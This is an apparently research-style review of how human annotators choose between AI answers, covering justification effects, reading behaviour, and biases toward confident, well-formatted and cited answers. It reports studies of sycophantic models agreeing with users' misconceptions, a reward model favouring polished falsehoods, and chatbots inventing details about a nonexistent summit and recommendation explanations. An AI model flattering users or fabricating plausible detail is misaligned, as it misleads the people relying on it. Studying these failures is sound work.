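Chance could account for some of the rest. Suppose annotators who saw no difference flipped a coin to decide which answer to label "slightly better". Three annotators would all agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, keeping the three most similar labels raises the chance of a unanimous result to 62.5%. With five, at least three labels always match, so every pair would show a "consistent" preference. The share of the 45.5% that is due to chance therefore depends on how many pairs went to more than three people.

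This figure is much weaker evidence than Slovic's 88%, because Slovic's subjects had each made the two options equal in their own judgment, whereas here the options are equal only on average across a group. The result also doesn't show which attribute decided the choice.

Another way to find close calls is to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 of their comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called that answer "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

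These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they should have known what they wanted, yet about a third of their preferences had changed three days later. Some of those may have changed to "about the same", which this study allowed. Strong preferences changed less often than slight ones, as one would expect, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless used only the strong preferences to build and test their reward model.

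A value-based model with random error also predicts unstable choices, so they are not evidence for reason-based choice. If someone has an 80% chance of picking the answer she favours each time she is asked, her two choices will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, which is the figure the study found.

If anything, a strong tie-breaking habit should make close calls more stable, because an annotator who always falls back on the tidier answer will pick the same one each time. The 59% repeat rate for slight preferences therefore suggests that no single habit dominated these choices, though 29 comparisons from at most ten people are weak evidence. Developers also can't assume that repeatable labels are accurate, since annotators can follow a habit as consistently as they apply sound judgement.

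### How annotators read

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what annotators looked at before choosing. They blurred the prompt and both answers, so annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The 300 annotators judged 1,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, with three people judging each pair. Each earned $3 for completing a tutorial and judging ten pairs.

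Annotators re-read something in 54% of trials. They re-read the answer they ended up choosing in 38% of trials, the prompt in 26%, and the rejected answer in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen answer last. Annotators also skipped more words in the rejected answer (about 22 on average) than in the chosen one (16), mostly towards the end.

De Langis and colleagues suggest that annotators prefer to confirm that their choice is good rather than verify that the other answer is bad. Annotators might do this because they are gathering support for a choice they are about to make, or because they have already decided on the merits and are making a last check before clicking. The mouse data show where people looked but not what they were looking for, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

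The skipping matters under either explanation, because an annotator who stops reading halfway can't credit an answer for a correction or a useful caveat in its last paragraph. She may also miss a late error in the answer she prefers. De Langis and colleagues did not find that people who read less disagreed more with other annotators, but agreement is a poor test of whether skipping does harm, since three people who all stop early can miss the same thing.

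Back-and-forth reading seems to be a sign of a hard choice. About 18% of annotators looped between the two answers. Loops were more common among annotators who disagreed with others, while simple re-reading was more common among those who agreed. People did not re-read more when the two answers were similar in meaning, so similarity may be a poor guide to which comparisons people find hard.

Agreement was low overall, at 0.25 on a scale similar to Nvidia's, and the new labels matched the dataset's original ones 59% of the time. The pace may be part of the reason. People spent roughly a third of a second per word, or about a minute and a half on a typical pair of answers totaling about 270 words. At 30 cents a pair, they had little incentive to look up facts. An annotator can see an answer's layout and tone immediately, while checking its claims takes extra time for apparently no extra pay.

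The recruits also needed an approval rating of at least 95% on the platform that supplied them. An annotator who wants to keep her rating high may think about how the client will judge her choice, even when nobody asks her to explain it.

### Expecting to defend a choice

The most direct evidence that this kind of concern can change choices is Simonson's attraction-effect result. In the main study, 372 students faced the same shopping choices under one of two conditions. Half answered anonymously and were told their answers would stay confidential. The other half printed their names, initialled each page, and were told that the class would evaluate their decisions and might ask for a justification.

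Simonson compared the share of students who chose an option when the list included a clearly worse version of it with the share who chose it when the list included a clearly worse version of its rival. For beers and cars, the difference was on average about 17 percentage points larger among students who expected to defend their choices. A separate group of 100 students judged an option easier to justify, and less likely to draw criticism, when the list also contained an option it clearly beat, which confirmed part of the explanation.

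The compromise effect grew in a pilot study when participants expected their choices to be reviewed, but not reliably in the main study. Students thought a middle option was less likely to attract criticism but not easier to justify, since it isn't the best on anything. Avoiding criticism and having a good argument are therefore different motives, and an annotator who fears a reviewer may prefer an answer that nobody will question to one she can argue for.

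Most labelling tasks don't have a third option like Simonson's, but the study also included choices between just two products. Among students who expected their choices to be reviewed, 73% chose the more expensive, higher-rated beer, compared with 64% of the other students. For cars, 44% chose the smoother ride over the better economy, compared with 33%. These choices are closer to an annotator's, because the options stayed the same and only the need to justify changed. But each group had only about 60 students, so the differences of 9 and 11 points could be due to chance.

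The beer results suggest how people choose when they have some idea of the reviewer's taste. When the list contained a worse version of the better-rated beer, expecting review raised that beer's share from 67% to 87%. When the list contained a worse version of the cheap beer instead, expecting review barely changed the cheap beer's share, from 42% to 44%. Simonson thought many students expected classmates to approve of the higher-quality beer. Annotators have much better information about their reviewers' taste, because the guidelines describe it.

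### Stopping to analyse reasons

Simonson's shopping choices, like most of those in the earlier experiments, had no right answer. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared people's preferences with those of experts. In their first study, 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with trained tasters than the other students did.

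In their second study, Wilson and Schooler asked 243 students to choose among psychology courses, and used the opinions of students who had already taken the courses as the expert standard. One group wrote down reasons for and against taking each course. Another rated every piece of information about every course. Both groups' choices matched the expert standard less well than those of a control group that just read the information. The effect was smaller for the students who wrote reasons. Their course ratings did not differ significantly from the control group's, but they were less likely to register for the highly rated courses.

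Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons draws people's attention to criteria that aren't the best ones, which they then use to choose. Rating many attributes, by contrast, makes the options seem more alike, so people discriminate between them less. Nvidia's annotators did both, scoring each answer on five attributes and then writing a justification. If the course results carried over, the ratings would make more pairs seem close, and writing a justification would then lead annotators to choose based on whichever difference is easiest to put into words.

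There are good reasons to doubt that these findings carry over completely to annotation. Most people lack the vocabulary to explain why one jam tastes better than another. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out that expert tasters have learned the words for subtle distinctions, so the jam result may apply mainly to choices that are hard to put into words. The merits of an answer about tax law are easier to describe than the taste of jam, at least for someone who knows tax law. Someone who doesn't may sense that something is off about the second paragraph and find that as hard to explain as a preference for a jam.

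The harm also depends on how good people's initial judgement is. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged that thinking about reasons might lead people to better-informed attitudes. Their argument that the change can do damage assumes that people left alone often form satisfactory preferences. That is plausible for jam, because tasting it gives an immediate and fairly reliable signal. It is much less plausible for an unfamiliar factual question, where the annotator's first impression may come from an answer's confident tone and neat layout. Having to find a reason could then prompt her to check the content.

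### Writing a rationale

If justifying a choice simply made people more careful, it should protect them from superficial influences such as wording. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) tested this in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* with 365 Princeton students, half of whom had to give a brief rationale for each choice. They used seven problems known to produce framing effects, in which people choose differently when essentially the same options are worded differently. In the best known, people choose between a programme to fight a disease that has a certain outcome and one that is risky. When the problem described lives saved, 28% took the risky programme, compared with 68% when it described deaths.

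All seven problems produced framing effects, and giving a rationale did not reduce them. LeBoeuf and Shafir ran 28 tests of whether the effect of wording depended on justification, on how much people enjoy thinking, or on both. Only one was significant, and it was the opposite of what we would see if giving a rationale reduced framing effects. In a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, wording affected people who wrote a rationale but had no clear effect on those who didn't. One significant result in 28 tests is about what chance would produce.

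Earlier studies had mixed results. A few found smaller framing effects when people had to explain their choices, but in one, the participants had spent 50 minutes thinking about the problem before choosing. LeBoeuf and Shafir's study was larger and covered more problems, so it deserves more weight.

The result weakens the hope that a justification box makes annotators less superficial, but it is less of a problem for reason-based choice than it might seem. Someone who reads that 400 people will certainly die already has a reason to gamble, and asking for a rationale just makes her write it down. Simonson's students, by contrast, got an argument from the worse option on the list, and they valued that argument more when they had an audience.

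Apart from any change in a framing effect, giving a rationale could shift choices in the same direction whatever the wording, and in one of the seven problems it did. When students voted for one of two political candidates, 56% of those who gave no rationale chose Carl, compared with 40% of those who gave one. That difference is hard to attribute to chance, even after allowing for seven problems. None of the other six showed a comparably reliable shift. So asking for a reason can change choices substantially, but it usually doesn't, and the study gives no way to predict when it will.

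In a second study, 292 students saw both versions of two problems, separated by other tasks. Students who enjoy thinking were more consistent across the versions: 79% chose the same disease programme both times, compared with 65% of the rest. Yet the wording of the first version they saw influenced them just as much as it influenced the others. Reflection helped them avoid contradicting an earlier answer, which an annotator who sees each pair only once doesn't have.

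### Who reads the justification

The effect of having to justify a judgement depends a lot on the audience. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on people who expect to answer for their judgements, and sets out when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Experiments often find that people process information more vigilantly when they must answer for their accuracy. The National Academies, discussing the same research in connection with intelligence analysis, concluded that accountability is "no panacea" and that any reform based on it needs careful field trials.

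*Do the Right Thing* simulated a meeting about advertising copy with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead the staff to emphasise information that was socially acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information.

Having to justify a choice can lead an annotator toward the correct answer or away from it, depending on what the reviewer checks. If the reviewer knows the subject and checks the facts, the correct answer is the easiest to defend, so the annotator has a good reason to look things up. If the reviewer only checks that the written reason fits the guidelines, the annotator just needs an acceptable argument, and "better formatted and easier to follow" will pass as a reason for choosing the wing answer with the false second step.

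None of the labelling studies here can show how often this happens, because none varied the need to justify while keeping the answers the same. Nvidia's annotators all had to write a justification. Everyone in the mouse-tracking study picked a rationale from a short list after choosing, and everyone in the memory study could add an optional note. The experiments with beer, jam, courses and framing make it plausible that requiring a justification changes some close decisions. They also suggest that many labels would stay the same, but they give no reliable estimate of how many would get worse.

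## Do annotators favour confident, detailed and well-formatted answers over better ones?

A firm tone, numbered steps or a list of references gives an annotator an easily visible reason to choose an answer. If annotators decide close calls by picking the answer that is easiest to justify, answers with these features should win more often than their quality warrants.

Confident, detailed and well-formatted answers tend to win more often, usually by a few percentage points and not in every dataset. There is less evidence that annotators choose them over better answers, because most researchers recorded which features the winning answer had without checking which answer was right. There is even less evidence that these answers win because they are easy to justify.

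Some of the evidence comes from paid annotators. Much of the rest comes from public "arenas", websites where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Arena users usually choose their own questions, and they don't have to defend their votes.

### Assertiveness

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested tone directly in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions under hidden instructions. One instruction was to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if the model knew the topic very well. Another was to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. A third asked for complex language, and a fourth for short, simple words.

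One group of annotators rated the quality of the 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

Annotators missed many factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without a special instruction, but the researchers' own checks found fewer in the cautious ones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Annotators also gave the cautious answers the lowest quality ratings.

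Complexity had less effect than assertiveness. Annotators reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones. Across all answers, rated quality correlated with both assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). The causation could run in either direction, since a good answer may also sound more assertive.

The instructions changed more than tone. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison, but the remaining answers still differed in length and content. Answers written to sound defensive and unfamiliar with their topic also exaggerate honest hedging. The experiment shows that tone can distort judgements of accuracy, but not how much an ordinary "probably" lowers an answer's perceived accuracy.

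Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for hedges in four datasets of comparisons, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Annotators chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than answers with an expression of certainty, such as "I'm sure". But they also chose plain answers 9% more often than answers with an expression of certainty. So annotators disliked doubt, but they did not prefer emphatic confidence to a plain statement. In the wing example, A would lose votes because it hedges, but adding "definitely" to B would not win it any more.

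One reason may be that people read a plain statement as a confident one. In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of a model's answers and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

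Disliking hedges may also be reasonable. When the same researchers put multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, the models were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% of the time when they expressed doubt. Guessing would have scored 25%. An annotator who can't check the facts would therefore be more likely to pick a correct answer if she preferred the one without hedges, even though nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

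These tests used models that are now several generations old. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the work on reliance to GPT-4o and several languages, but relying on a single answer is a different task from choosing between two.

### Well-written falsehoods

An answer can be persuasive without sounding especially certain. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) studied answers that tell users what they already believe. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, well written and authoritative the answers were. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer the annotator chose.

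A regression on the 23 features correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model fitted to the same training data. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. GPT-4 judged the features, and answers it considered truthful were also more likely to be chosen.

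The second experiment tests more directly whether annotators prefer better answers, because Sharma and colleagues knew which answer was right. They collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a model wrote a correction that explained the mistake and a well-argued reply that agreed with the misconception. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without access to the internet. The misconceptions were someone else's, so flattery was unlikely to sway them.

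The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers deliberately made the test tough by generating 4,096 versions of each false reply and using a reward model to pick the best. False answers in ordinary comparisons get far less polishing. The results show that good writing can lead non-experts to prefer a false answer, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

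A further comparison replaced people with the Claude 2 reward model, which Anthropic trained partly on annotators' labels. The model scored the false reply higher 95% of the time when the correction was just a sentence such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." It usually scored the correction higher when an explanation was included, although on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. A true answer may therefore need to include an explanation to be preferred. The crowdworkers never saw the bare corrections, so it is unknown whether people would reject them as often.

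### Length and formatting

Arena operators noticed early that long, heavily formatted answers collect votes. In 2024 LMArena, an arena formerly called Chatbot Arena, introduced "style control". The method adds presentation to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB + g × d)))

Here sA and sB are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference between their answers in, say, length, and g is the weight that voters seem to give to length. The operator measures d from the answers, estimates the strengths and g from the votes, and ranks the models by strength alone. *SciArena* (2025), a study of an arena for scientific questions, reports a length weight of 0.25 in Chatbot Arena, 0.33 in an arena for answers based on web searches, and 0.141 in SciArena itself, where the voters are researchers. A weight of 0.25 turns an even contest into about 56–44 when one answer is longer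 by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary gap.

The most detailed recent analysis is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). It analyses about 137,000 French votes on answers from 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It controls for which model wrote each answer and measures only the text visible when the user voted. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

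| Feature | Considered alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

These are changes in odds, so they look larger than the changes in how often an answer wins. An 11% rise in the odds turns an even contest into about 53–47. Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. Long answers have more headings, lists and bold text, so a regression can't cleanly separate the effects of these features on the vote.

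In the fullest model, length raised an answer's odds of being chosen by 8.3% on average, but the effect was much larger for shorter answers. An extra standard deviation of length raised the odds by 44.6% among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. This is consistent with voters penalising incomplete answers and caring much less about length once an answer seems complete.

Even if style only slightly influences each vote, it can affect a ranking, because a model that always uses a lot of bold text benefits in every comparison. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, controlling for style moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and a Mistral model from second to 28th.

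None of this shows that voters picked worse answers. Zilinskas and colleagues didn't measure whether answers were correct, and a good writer may use headings because the content needs them. Separating the effect of formatting from the effect of quality would take an experiment that changes the formatting but keeps the words the same.

### References

Citations are a useful test of this question because readers can count them without opening them. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on search-based answers and sorted citations by whether the source supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. Supporting citations raised an answer's chance of winning (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant ones raised it almost as much (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

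If voters favour citations that don't support the claim as much as citations that do, they are probably responding to the mere presence of a citation. This is some of the best evidence that a visible feature can win votes without making an answer better, although an irrelevant source might still interest some readers.

*OmniScientist* (2025) describes a similar pattern in votes on literature reviews. Answers with more citations did better even when they discussed each work only briefly, and answers that cited fewer but more important works often lost. These observations come from examples, and the paper does not estimate the effect of citations separately from that of length or coverage.

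Researchers seem less impressed by the number of citations than voters in the search arena are. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,249 SciArena comparisons by 102 researchers, who could open the cited sources. The researchers favoured citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. An answer's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points when its sources were one standard deviation more varied, but fell by 3.5 points when it had more citations in total.

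The second result may be consistent with the seemingly opposite one from the search arena, because Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of the total number of citations while holding their variety constant. With variety fixed, extra citations will often repeat the same few works. Researchers may like answers that draw on many sources but dislike ones that repeat the same names after every sentence.

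A smaller dataset in the same study, with 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training, showed the same pattern with larger effects. Some of its answers had citations that didn't match their own reference lists, and a one-standard-deviation increase in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. A mismatch is a real fault that is also easy to point out, so the penalty is equally consistent with annotators choosing the better answer and with their choosing the one that is easier to justify.

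*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail how references hide errors. Three researchers judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. The last round included questions about things that don't exist. When asked about an invented summit on AI and democracy in Brussels, Gemini described the event and listed its outcomes. It cited credible sources on topics such a summit might have covered, but none about the summit itself.

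Oliveira and colleagues report that the judges relied more on surface cues as the material got denser and accepted some well-formed but wrong answers. Even academics who knew they were looking for errors found it burdensome to check every source. The study had three judges and did not compare answers with and without references, so it illustrates how this can happen but does not measure how often it does.

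### Results that point the other way

Length, positive sentiment and polite wording made almost no difference to which answers annotators chose in the HH-RLHF dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that chosen answers were on average only about three words longer than rejected ones. The correlation with being chosen was about 0.02 for positive sentiment and −0.01 for polite wording.

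Averages near zero can hide effects that cancel out. HH-RLHF mixes ordinary requests for help, where a fuller answer is an advantage, with attempts to get harmful answers, where it may be a fault. Oprea and Bâra also found that adding length to a reward model improved its predictions slightly, while adding length, toxicity, refusals and relevance together improved them much more. So these results rule out a strong general preference for longer or more polite answers, but not a preference that depends on the question.

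The effect of length is inconsistent elsewhere too. In the SciArena comparisons that Hou and colleagues analysed, longer answers did slightly worse after allowing for citations and content, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In their smaller dataset, one standard deviation of extra length raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points. The two datasets had different annotators and different pairs of models, so any single figure for "length bias" is suspect.

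The evidence on legibility is even more mixed. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had reworded, and preferred the reworded versions for clarity. The effect was moderate, and people still chose a substantial number of the human originals. In Compar:IA, by contrast, standard readability scores added almost nothing once the analysis included length and formatting.

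In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 216 people rate short explanations of why a system had recommended a film. Explanations with longer words and sentences tended to get higher ratings (the correlation between ratings and a standard measure of reading ease was −0.307). Longer explanations also tended to get higher ratings (the correlation with word count was 0.458).

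This counts against the idea that people simply prefer whatever is easiest to read. But the harder explanations may have won because they gave more detail, and the study doesn't separate detail from reading difficulty. The reading-ease formula also doesn't measure structure, and an explanation with long words can still be easy to follow. Neither measure shows whether a reader could check the explanation.

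In the same study, participants rated fuller but false explanations above short ones based on fact. The shortest explanations, usually a single sentence, came from the path the system had actually followed to reach its recommendation, and they got the lowest average rating, 3.12 out of 5. The highest, 3.63, went to explanations by gpt-oss-120b, a model from 2025, which had no information about the user's viewing history or how the system worked and so had to make up both. Participants had little chance of noticing that these details were invented.

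### Four explanations

At least four explanations fit the finding that annotators choose confident, detailed and well-sourced answers, and they make different predictions. One is that such choices are easy to justify.

1. *People value the features for themselves.* Someone looking for advice may want the main points in bold, just as a cook wants the ingredients in a list. Her preference should persist when she knows that two answers have the same content, and it should depend on whether the feature is useful for the task.
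2. *Confidence is a sensible cue when people can't check the truth.* References and detail can work in the same way, since someone who knows a subject can usually supply both. These features should then matter less to people who know the subject or can open the sources. People should also learn to discount a feature that keeps misleading them.
3. *Fluent or familiar text feels better.* A reader may mistake the ease of reading for a merit of the answer. If so, easier text should win even in private ratings, and the reader needn't be able to say what she liked about it.
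4. *The features make the choice defensible.* They should then matter more when an annotator expects to explain her choice, even though the answers are the same. Features that she can name should also have more influence than equally attractive ones that are hard to put into words.

The first three fit a value-based account, because the annotator picks the answer that seems best to her. Only the fourth is reason-based choice.

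### Which explanations the studies support

Several of the most striking results don't distinguish between the four explanations. For example, annotators were more likely to fall for a convincing falsehood when the misconception was hard. All four predict this, because an annotator who can't tell which answer is true will choose based on whatever else influences her.

In the French votes, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when users voted after one question, but by only 3.1% when they had asked more than one. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that users may rely less on visible cues once they have seen more of how each model behaves. Justifiability would also predict this drop, because longer conversations give users more reasons for a choice. And users decide whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

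The best evidence that people value formatting for itself is that its effect seems to depend on the task. In the French data, bold text helped most clearly in advice, summaries, code and explanations, and showed no clear benefit in translations, where there is little reason to emphasise anything. Code blocks helped in coding tasks and hurt slightly in writing tasks. These comparisons are rough because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks by keywords. They also cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 experiments in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people learn from instructional material, so voters may be right to like them.

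Adjusting the French ranking for formatting did not bring it closer to benchmarks that don't use votes. This is a second, weaker hint that formatting doesn't merely fool voters, since removing its influence should then have improved the match. The ranking's correlation with a broad index of model capabilities was 0.717 before the adjustment and 0.703 after it. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with all seven benchmarks, though none of the differences was statistically clear. But the benchmarks test skills such as mathematics and coding, not whether one particular answer was correct, so this check could easily miss a bias in individual votes.

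The idea that annotators value a feature for itself doesn't explain the results on tone as well. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of annotators to mark factual errors, not to say what they liked, and enjoying a confident tone is no reason to find fewer errors in a confident answer. The tone seems to have changed what annotators believed about the facts, as the second and third explanations predict.

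Justifiability isn't needed to explain this result either, since an annotator who has missed an error may simply believe the answer. The reason-based account might still explain why annotators missed errors in assertive answers, because marking an error also takes a reason, and the annotator must be able to say what is wrong. It less easily explains why they marked more errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, when the cautious answers had fewer.

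The trivia game directly supports the idea that people use confidence as a cue. In another version, players saw the model's full answer, decided whether to rely on it and then learned whether they had been right. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one. When confident wording went with correct answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time. The questions were so obscure that players can't have known many of the answers, so they had learned to use the wording.

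Players were slower to unlearn it. In a version where some confident answers were wrong early on, they relied on the wrong ones 73% of the time. Their decisions were still only 86% correct in the rounds where the wording matched the truth. A sensible cue can therefore cause systematic errors when its reliability changes, and most annotators don't get the feedback that would let them notice.

The citation studies also fit this explanation. Users of a general search arena credited irrelevant sources almost as much as relevant ones, while researchers who could open the sources favoured correct attribution. But the two groups differed in expertise, questions and interface. Justifiability also predicts this contrast, since people who know enough about a subject can give a better reason for their choice than "it has more references".

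Fluency has the weakest support as a general explanation. It fits the preference for reworded scientific texts, but not the higher ratings for harder film explanations or the negligible effect of readability in the French votes. A broader version, in which a good first impression influences every other judgement, has better support. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts independently of the request. A confident tone could create such an impression as easily as smooth prose.

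The remaining explanation is that annotators choose the answer that is easiest to justify. This accounts for much of the evidence, since bold text, detail and references are easy to point to and a hedge is awkward to defend, but every result here can be explained without it. Arena users don't have to defend their votes to anyone, and visible features still influence them. They might want to justify a choice to themselves, as Simonson allowed, but that motive is hard to distinguish from thinking that the chosen answer is better.

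One detail of the French data counts mildly against the idea that annotators pick the answer that is easiest to justify. In the fullest analysis, varied vocabulary had the largest positive effect, raising an answer's odds of winning by 16.8%, compared with 11.0% for bold text. Voters notice bold text immediately and could easily mention it, but few would think to defend a choice by saying that the answer repeated fewer words. The comparison isn't decisive, because varied vocabulary may stand in for specific, technical content, which is easier to cite as a reason.

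The arena results don't rule out that justifiability matters more in paid annotation, where a reviewer may read the annotator's reasons. Testing this would require an experiment that varies whether annotators must explain their choices between model answers, as Simonson did with shopping choices.

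## What annotators' written explanations reveal about their choices

Nvidia asked annotators to explain their choices and published thousands of the replies. These explanations can look the same whether the reason led to the choice or was found afterward. On the reason-based account, the reason comes first and determines the choice. But an annotator may also pick an answer for its confident tone and then write down a good reason that had nothing to do with her choice.

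### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality and explained why. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

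Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by remembering how they made it. For example, a finer knit is a more plausible reason to like a pair of stockings than its place on a table. They listed several sources for these judgments, including the explicit rules of a group, and annotation guidelines are rules of this kind.

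If they are right, explanations should be accurate when the real cause is also the obvious one. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job applicant's file, varying five details such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants' reports of how these details affected their ratings correlated 0.94 with the actual effects for her intelligence, but −0.31 for how much they liked her. Other people, who had read only a summary of each detail, predicted the effects on the intelligence rating just as well (0.98) and did no better on liking. So even an accurate explanation may be only what anyone would have guessed.

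The stockings result has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The effect also isn't universal, since *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people favoured the middle item. A philosophical critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs from left to right and settled on the last, without knowing what made it seem better. People may therefore be able to report the process accurately, but a developer who reads explanations to find out what drives the labels needs to know the causes.

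People can also know much more about their choices than the stocking study suggests. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between rental homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a second. For choices between films, it was 0.57. Observers saw the same choices and earned more for accurate answers, but their correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The people choosing must therefore have known something that their choices alone didn't reveal.

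The conditions in this study favoured accurate self-reports. Every attribute that varied was on the list, the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and the reports described a pattern across 100 choices instead of the reason for one. An annotator probably knows whether she cares more about accuracy than length, but she is less likely to know that a firm tone made an answer seem accurate, as may have happened in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. Her explanation that "this one is more accurate" can then be honest but omit the effect of tone.

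### Explaining an answer one didn't choose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested annotators' explanations by switching the answer they had to explain. The method comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that a researcher has swapped their choice for the alternative. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice, sometimes while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

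Wu recruited 50 annotators through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After ten of the choices, Wu showed the annotator a new page with a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of those ten pages, the answer was the one the annotator had rejected.

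Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Wu then had language models compare each explanation with both answers and checked the results by hand.

| What the explanation contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the answer the annotator had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
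| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

In one of the 42 cases where the explanation matched the swapped answer, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The annotator had chosen an answer about the planet Venus appearing as a bright star at dawn. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the annotator praised that answer as specific and accurate.

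Those 42 cases are the clearest evidence that people can invent reasons for a choice they didn't make. They make up about a fifth of the swaps, far less than the headline 91%. In the 69 cases where the explanation matched the original choice, the annotators seem to have remembered what they liked about it. They may have written from memory without reading the page, or noticed the swap and said nothing. The 71 vague explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", could apply to either response.

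Trust in the interface could explain many of the missed swaps. The page presented the swapped answer as the annotator's own choice, without showing the other answer or a label to check against. An annotator who felt something was wrong could easily conclude that she had clicked the wrong button. She also had an approval rating to protect, like the recruits in the mouse-tracking study. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people described the swaps although they hadn't objected to any. Wu acknowledges that professional labelling tools often keep both answers on screen, which would make a swap much easier to spot.

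The effective sample is also smaller than 200 trials, because each of the 50 annotators saw four swaps. All 18 objections came from 11 annotators, and the other 39 objected to none of their swaps. Wu's 95% confidence interval for the share of swaps that went undetected, 86% to 94%, is probably too narrow if it treats each trial as independent.

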